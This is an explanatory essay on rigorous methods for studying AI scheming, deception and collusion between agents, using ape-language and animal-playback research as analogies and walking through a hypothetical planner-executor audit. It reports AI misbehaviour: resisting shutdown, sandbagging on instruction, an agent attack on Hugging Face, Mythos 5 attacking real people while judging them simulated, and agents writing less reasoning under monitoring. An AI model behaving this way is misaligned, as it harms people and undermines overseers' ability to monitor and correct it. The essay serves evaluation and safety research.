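*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, treats attempts to teach language to apes as a warning for research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. This looked like an invented name, but she might have been signing "water" and "bird" separately because both were in front of her. An anecdote cannot show how often such a fitting pair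 would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace had high hopes for another chimpanzee, Nim, and systematically recorded its interactions with trainers. The videos showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. The horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, had also been responding to unintended cues from its trainer. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a series of requests for an orange, with no evidence of grammar.

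Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in many studies of scheming, including reliance on striking examples, missing controls and language that assumes intentions. In one well-known study, researchers instructed models to underperform on certain questions, and the models did. This shows that the models could follow the instruction, but not that they would underperform without being told to. In another study, in which models played chess, researchers allowed an unexpected move to count as a hack because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, although it might equally have played badly.

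Some results may also seem alarming largely because of the story around them. For example, a model given conflicting instructions about shutting down may sometimes keep running. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether it is just as inconsistent when given conflicting instructions about which of two desserts to choose.

They criticize the evidence available by mid-2025 and do not claim that scheming is impossible. Following instructions is a poor explanation for the later attack on Hugging Face, for example, because OpenAI had meant those agents to work alone.

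*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) also warns against the opposite error, which is to conclude from a failed test that an ability is missing. Early tests suggested that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object after an experimenter moved it inside a container. Later research found that the container distracted them, and other tests suggest that they do have the ability. Similarly, language models have made mistakes with large numbers partly because they process text in chunks that may split a number awkwardly. When researchers reduced this problem, the models' arithmetic improved greatly.

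An executor might seem to ignore a warning about invoice 100100100 when it has only failed to match the number. Before drawing a conclusion, the experimenter should check that the executor can pick out the right invoice when asked directly, and repeat the test with short names.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of a claim does not make it more likely to be true, so they do not accept weak evidence of scheming just because scheming would be so dangerous. An overseer can still take precautions on weak evidence. It may be worth closing a suspicious channel even when there is only a small chance that the agents are plotting, for the same reason that a vervet takes cover at a doubtful alarm.

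### Whether the sender intended the effect

A playback experiment reveals little about the sender's intentions, because the message is a recording. A recommendation will have the same effect on the executor whether the coordinator wrote it to cause a payment, copied it from a template or made a mistake. To investigate intention, the experimenter has to vary the sender's situation and see whether its messages change.

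Seyfarth and Cheney report that roosters give many alarm calls to a hawk silhouette when another chicken is present but almost none when alone. A rooster could respond to company in this way without any idea of what its companion knows. A study of wild chimpanzees comes closer to testing for an intention to inform. The chimpanzees were more likely to call at a snake if other group members were probably unaware of it. Wheeler and Fischer consider this suggestive, though researchers dispute whether chimpanzees understand what others know.

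Studies of ape gestures also look at when the ape stops. If it keeps gesturing until its partner responds in a particular way, that response was probably its goal. An experimenter can test a coordinator similarly by telling it that the executor already knows about the bank account, or that the executor has misunderstood the warning and is about to pay. If the coordinator leaves out the warning in the first case and explains it differently in the second, it is adapting its messages to their effect. A coordinator instructed to make sure the executor understands may only be doing as it was told, so the experimenter should repeat the test without that instruction.

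Showing that a signal was deceptive takes more evidence than the receiver's response. Summerfield and colleagues note that a deceptive agent must privately keep an accurate account of the facts while misleading another. Suppose the coordinator writes that a manager has approved invoice 7, when its records show no approval. The experimenter can restart the coordinator from just before that message and ask it to list unapproved invoices for an auditor. If invoice 7 appears on the list, the coordinator had access to the truth. The case for deception is stronger if the coordinator stops making the false statement whenever payment would no longer serve its goal.

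### Whether the agents cooperated

A receiver can use a signal without cooperating with the sender. Seyfarth and Cheney describe a bat in Panama that finds túngara frogs by their mating calls and eats them. A playback experiment would show that the calls guide the bat, but the frogs have no interest in helping it. An agent may likewise depend on another agent's working notes even though the other agent never meant to communicate. The drongo's false alarms are the reverse case, in which the sender benefits at the receiver's expense.

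To test for cooperation, the experimenter should first measure how each agent's results change when a placebo replaces the real message. If only one agent does better with the real message, the exchange looks more like eavesdropping or manipulation. If both do, they may still be pursuing separate goals that happen to coincide. The experimenter can then change the task so that helping worsens the sender's own results. The sender gives better evidence of cooperation if it still sends useful messages and adjusts them to the receiver's needs, provided its instructions do not require it to help.

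When a coordinator falsely reports an approval and the executor pays, the two may have colluded, or the coordinator may have deceived the executor. The experimenter can rerun the decision and show the executor a record that no approval exists. An executor that had only been deceived should stop. One that still pays may be colluding, but it may also be deferring to the coordinator against its own evidence, as many receivers did in the experiments by Gong and colleagues. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can change the coordinator's final message to advise waiting. A deferential executor should wait, while one committed to an earlier plan may pay anyway.

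## A worked audit of a two-agent team

Two software agents, a planner and an executor, keep a company's documents up to date. Each task involves a document with two versions, such as two price lists, only one of which is current. The planner reads the change log, tells the executor which file is current and asks it to correct an entry. The executor then edits one of the two files. It cannot open the change log, and nothing inside the files shows which is current. The company wants to know whether the executor acts on what the planner tells it.

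This team and all the results of its audit are hypothetical, although the content effects are similar in size to those Zhu measured. For simplicity, the planner is right in every task.

### Decisions before the first run

The auditor first writes down the claim to test, which is that the content of the planner's message makes the executor more likely to edit the file the message names. The response measure is the share of tasks in which the executor edits that file. A program can check this from the files afterwards, so nobody has to interpret the executor's behaviour. Runs that crash or end without an edit stay in the total as failures, just as Zhang and Emu scored answers their program could not read as zero. Dropping these runs would bias the comparison if one kind of message caused more crashes.

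The auditor also needs to decide how small an effect would still matter. If the planner costs $0.50 per task and an edit to the wrong file costs $5 to put right, the planner pays for itself only if it prevents a wrong edit in at least

0.50 / 5 = 10% of tasks

A placebo would use almost no resources, so these 10 percentage points have to come from the messages' content. An auditor mainly worried about false messages would base the margin on the damage a misdirected edit could do, and might choose a much smaller margin.

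Writing all this down in advance prevents the auditor from later choosing whichever comparison looks best. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They registered predictions that their method of forecasting a new model's misbehaviour would beat each of two simpler methods. It beat one of them (p = 0.047), but not the other, which forecast that misbehaviour would stay at its previous rate (p = 0.66).

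### How many tasks and messages

Every task goes through every condition, so the auditor compares the executor's choices on the same task. The number of tasks needed depends on how often those choices differ between two conditions. If they differ in a share *d* of tasks and the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than a margin *m* requires about

*n* = 8.6 × *d* / *m*²

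In a pilot, the choices differ in 30% of tasks. With a margin of 10 points, *n* is 8.6 × 0.3 / 0.01, or about 260. A margin of 5 points would have required more than 1,000. Detecting a true effect of 10 points takes about 230. The auditor chooses 300 tasks.

Each task has its own planner message, and several people and models write a separate placebo and rewording for each message. Running a few messages many times would take less work but add little evidence, as the formula for effective sample size shows. The tasks also need variety, because 300 tasks about price lists would support a claim only about price lists.

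### Branching at delivery

The planner works on each task once. The auditor saves the planner's message and the executor's complete state just before the message arrives, including its instructions, conversation history, tools, notes and files. Every run then starts from a copy of that state. If the planner redid the task for each condition, its messages might differ in ways the auditor did not intend.

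*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends this kind of control for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behavior. The same agent should continue from the same restored state, with only the claimed cause changed in its history. The paper also notes that existing replay methods do not measure how faithfully they restore that state. For the two-agent team, a program can compare the executor's full input across conditions and stop the audit if anything outside the message differs, even a timestamp.

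The auditor also runs every task a second time with the real message, because an agent may choose differently by chance. *ReplayRCA* (2026) cites a dataset in which rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired 6.9% of them. In this audit, the executor changes its choice in 21 of the 300 repeats (7%).

### Six conditions and how to read them

One task involves two files, "prices_final" and "prices_march", of which "prices_march" is current. Outdated files often have reassuring names like "final", so without advice the executor tends to choose the wrong one. Every run ends with the executor editing exactly one file.

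| Condition | Example of what the executor receives | Edits the file the planner named |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Only the request to correct the entry | 30% |
| Placebo | "The planning step is complete." | 36% |
| Message from another task | "The current staff rota is rota_week9. Edit that one." | 38% |
| Real message, reworded | "Make the change in prices_march, which has the latest figures." | 71% |
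| Real message | "The current price list is prices_march. Edit that one." | 74% |
| Message reversed | "The current price list is prices_final. Edit that one." | 22% |

The intervals below also depend on how many of the 300 tasks had different outcomes in the two conditions:

| Contrast | Difference in points | Tasks with different outcomes | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: placebo against no message | 36 − 30 = 6 | 60 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
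| Topic: message from another task against placebo | 38 − 36 = 2 | 60 | −2.2 to 6.2 |
| Wording: real message against reworded | 74 − 71 = 3 | 45 | −0.7 to 6.7 |
| Content: real message against message from another task | 74 − 38 = 36 | 138 | 30.5 to 41.5 |
| Direction: real message against reversed | 74 − 22 = 52 | 174 | 46.7 to 57.3 |

The presence effect is probably real but small, though the auditor cannot quite rule out an effect of 10 points. Recommending an irrelevant file makes no meaningful difference compared with a placebo, so the executor is not just responding to the planner's commanding tone.

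Rewording also has little effect on average, but it changes the executor's choice in 45 tasks, while repeating the original message changes it in 21. Some rewordings therefore probably matter, with effects that largely cancel out in the average. The auditor should read those 45 pairs before concluding that wording is unimportant.

The content effect is far above the 10-point minimum, which supports the claim. The direction contrast is better evidence that the executor follows the recommendation itself, since reversing the recommendation moves the executor towards the other file. This contrast is larger than the content effect because it compares two messages with opposite recommendations.

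To compare how readily the executor follows true and reversed messages, let *f* be the share of tasks in which it does what the message recommends. In the rest, it chooses as it would after a message from another task. For the real message,

*f* + (1 − *f*) × 0.38 = 0.74, so *f* ≈ 0.58

and for the reversed one,

(1 − *f*) × 0.38 = 0.22, so *f* ≈ 0.42

The gap could be due to chance with 300 tasks. It could also mean that some reversed messages still contained the planner's original reasons.

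These results do not show that the company needs a separate planner. To test that, the auditor could give the executor the change log and add the self-generated message as a control.

### When the executor can check for itself

The auditor now repeats the experiment but lets the executor open the change log. A program records whether it does so before editing.

| Condition | Edits the file the planner named | Opens the change log first |
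|---|---|---|
| No message | 88% | 90% |
| Placebo | 87% | 88% |
| Message from another task | 87% | 88% |
| Real message, reworded | 92% | 45% |
| Real message | 93% | 44% |
| Message reversed | 61% | 52% |

The content effect falls from 36 points to 6. If the outcomes differ in 36 tasks, the effect's 90% interval is 2.8 to 9.2, which is below the 10-point minimum. The planner no longer prevents enough wrong edits to justify running it, although it saves the executor many checks.

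The executor relies appreciably on the planner. The real message halves the share of runs in which the executor opens the log, and the reversed message lowers the share of correct edits from 87% to 61%. A true message can reveal little of this reliance because the executor would usually have chosen the right file anyway.

The same figures show how accurate the planner needs to be. If a share *w* of its messages are wrong, and the executor treats them like the reversed ones, the team does as well as an executor working without messages when

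93(1 − *w*) + 61*w* = 88

so *w* = 5/32, or about 16%. A planner that is wrong more often than this makes the team less accurate.

### Results that would require other conclusions

Two other executors might produce these results for the same 300 tasks:

| Condition | Executor alerted by the topic | Executor dependent on wording |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 30% | 30% |
| Placebo | 36% | 36% |
| Message from another task | 38% | 38% |
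| Real message, reworded | 73% | 41% |
| Real message | 74% | 74% |
| Message reversed | 72% | 22% |

Both have the same 36-point content effect as the original executor. But the alerted executor chooses the current file almost as often when the message recommends the outdated one as when it recommends the current one. Perhaps the files show their dates somewhere, and the executor looks for them only when a message mentions that one version is current. In that case, the company could replace the planner with a fixed reminder to check the dates. An overseer who read the planner's recommendations would also misunderstand why the executor chose as it did.

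The wording-dependent executor follows the planner only when the message has its original form. It may need the sentence "Edit that one", or it may recognise a file name only in a certain position. To find out which feature matters, the auditor can restore one feature of the original wording at a time. Until then, the conclusion applies only to messages in the planner's current style, and a new version of the planner could break the team even if its messages were factually correct.

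### Delayed effects, several receivers and shared files

The auditor lets some runs continue through several later tasks to catch delayed effects. For a similar reason, some playback studies described by Fischer and colleagues followed an animal's behaviour for half an hour after the call. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents software that changes one step of a recorded run, lets the agent continue from there and compares the range of outcomes. Each branch needs many continuations because small chance differences can grow with every step.

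If a later task turns out differently, the auditor can delete the planner's message from the executor's history just after the first edit and rerun the later tasks. Any difference that remains must have passed through something the executor wrote or changed.

When one message goes to three executors, they may influence one another, just as a monkey may flee when its neighbour does. Because the executors are software, the auditor can replay the recorded behaviour of two and vary the message that reaches the third, which isolates the message's direct effect. To measure the effect on the whole team, the auditor can let all three respond freely. The sample size is then the number of independent team runs, not the number of executors.

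Shared files can also convey what the auditor meant to withhold. The planner might leave a note in a shared folder, rename a file or change its last-opened time. Zhang and Emu allow only the tested message to change among the paths between the agents. In the original audit, the executor might choose the named file in 30% of runs without a message if the auditor removes the planner's note, but in 66% if the note stays. If adding the real message while the note was still there raised the rate only to 76%, the message would seem to contribute 10 points, even though the executor relied heavily on the planner.

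The auditor should list everything the planner wrote or altered and test the message with and without those traces. If the auditor reverses the message, they must also reverse the traces.

### Executors that suspect a test

Primates quickly stop responding once they understand that a sound comes from an artificial source, and Fischer and colleagues have seen responses fade after a single playback. Meerkats, by contrast, repeatedly brought food to a loudspeaker playing pups' begging calls from inside a plastic bag.

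Recent AI models often consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model may have considered the possibility without believing it, and even if it did believe it, it may not have behaved differently as a result.

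cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this distinction about Anthropic's own audits of the same model. In 43% of transcripts, a judge found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its evaluation. In replications, it often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

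In the price-list audit, a suspicious executor might open the change log more often than it would at work, and so look less reliant on the planner. Suspicion that varies between conditions is worse, because if reversed messages look planted and the others do not, the direction contrast partly measures how well the executor spots a test. The auditor should therefore count signs of suspicion in each of the six conditions. Written reasoning may not reveal them all, since 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

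A stricter check is to give a separate copy of the model one transcript from the audit and one from real work and ask which is more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) found that four models picked the simulated audit in only 1–14% of pairs, when 50% would mean that they could not tell the difference. The range rose to 6–26% when a copy of the tested model criticised each simulated step and the model running the simulation revised it. In coding tasks, running the agent inside its normal working software raised the figure from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to 3% or less for four other models.

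Greater realism also changed the models' behavior. Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests but complied more often when they were hidden in routine work. A crudely reversed message could likewise make the executor look more careful than it is.

### Replaying real tasks

The auditor can use records of the team's real work instead of inventing tasks, stopping each record just before the planner's message arrives and branching from there. Williams and colleagues did something similar with ChatGPT conversations, keeping the real beginning and having a new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations, but also 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

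Real records therefore remove many of the clues that a task is artificial, but an executor may still call a tool whose answer depends on files or services that have since changed. Letting it act on the live systems would be dangerous, because testing a false message could then do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model also had the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services, a judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, up from 11.6%.

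A replay that imitates the real environment poorly can seriously distort results. In one kind of misbehaviour, a model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common in real use as the replay had predicted, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the replay and the real environment.

An executor may also notice that someone has altered its transcript. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted statements into models' own earlier output. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of insertions that contradicted its preferences and raised no false alarms on unaltered text. Models often returned to their usual answer without reporting anything odd. In some replayed transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags, which Opus 4.5 mentioned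 as a clue.

Changing the planner's message should be less conspicuous than changing the executor's own words, but the same precautions apply. The auditor should leave the executor's earlier steps alone, continue the run with the model that produced them and reproduce the original format exactly. If suspicion persists, the auditor can look for its source as AISI did, by summarising real tasks and running them in the test environment. Suspicion that appears only in the test environment probably comes from the environment rather than the task.

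Replay covers only situations that have already occurred. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. Replay also does not show whether the executor behaves the same way in live use. For low-stakes tasks with edits that are easy to undo, the company could check this by replacing a small random share of the planner's live messages with placebos and comparing the resulting difference in the executor's behavior with the difference found in the replay.
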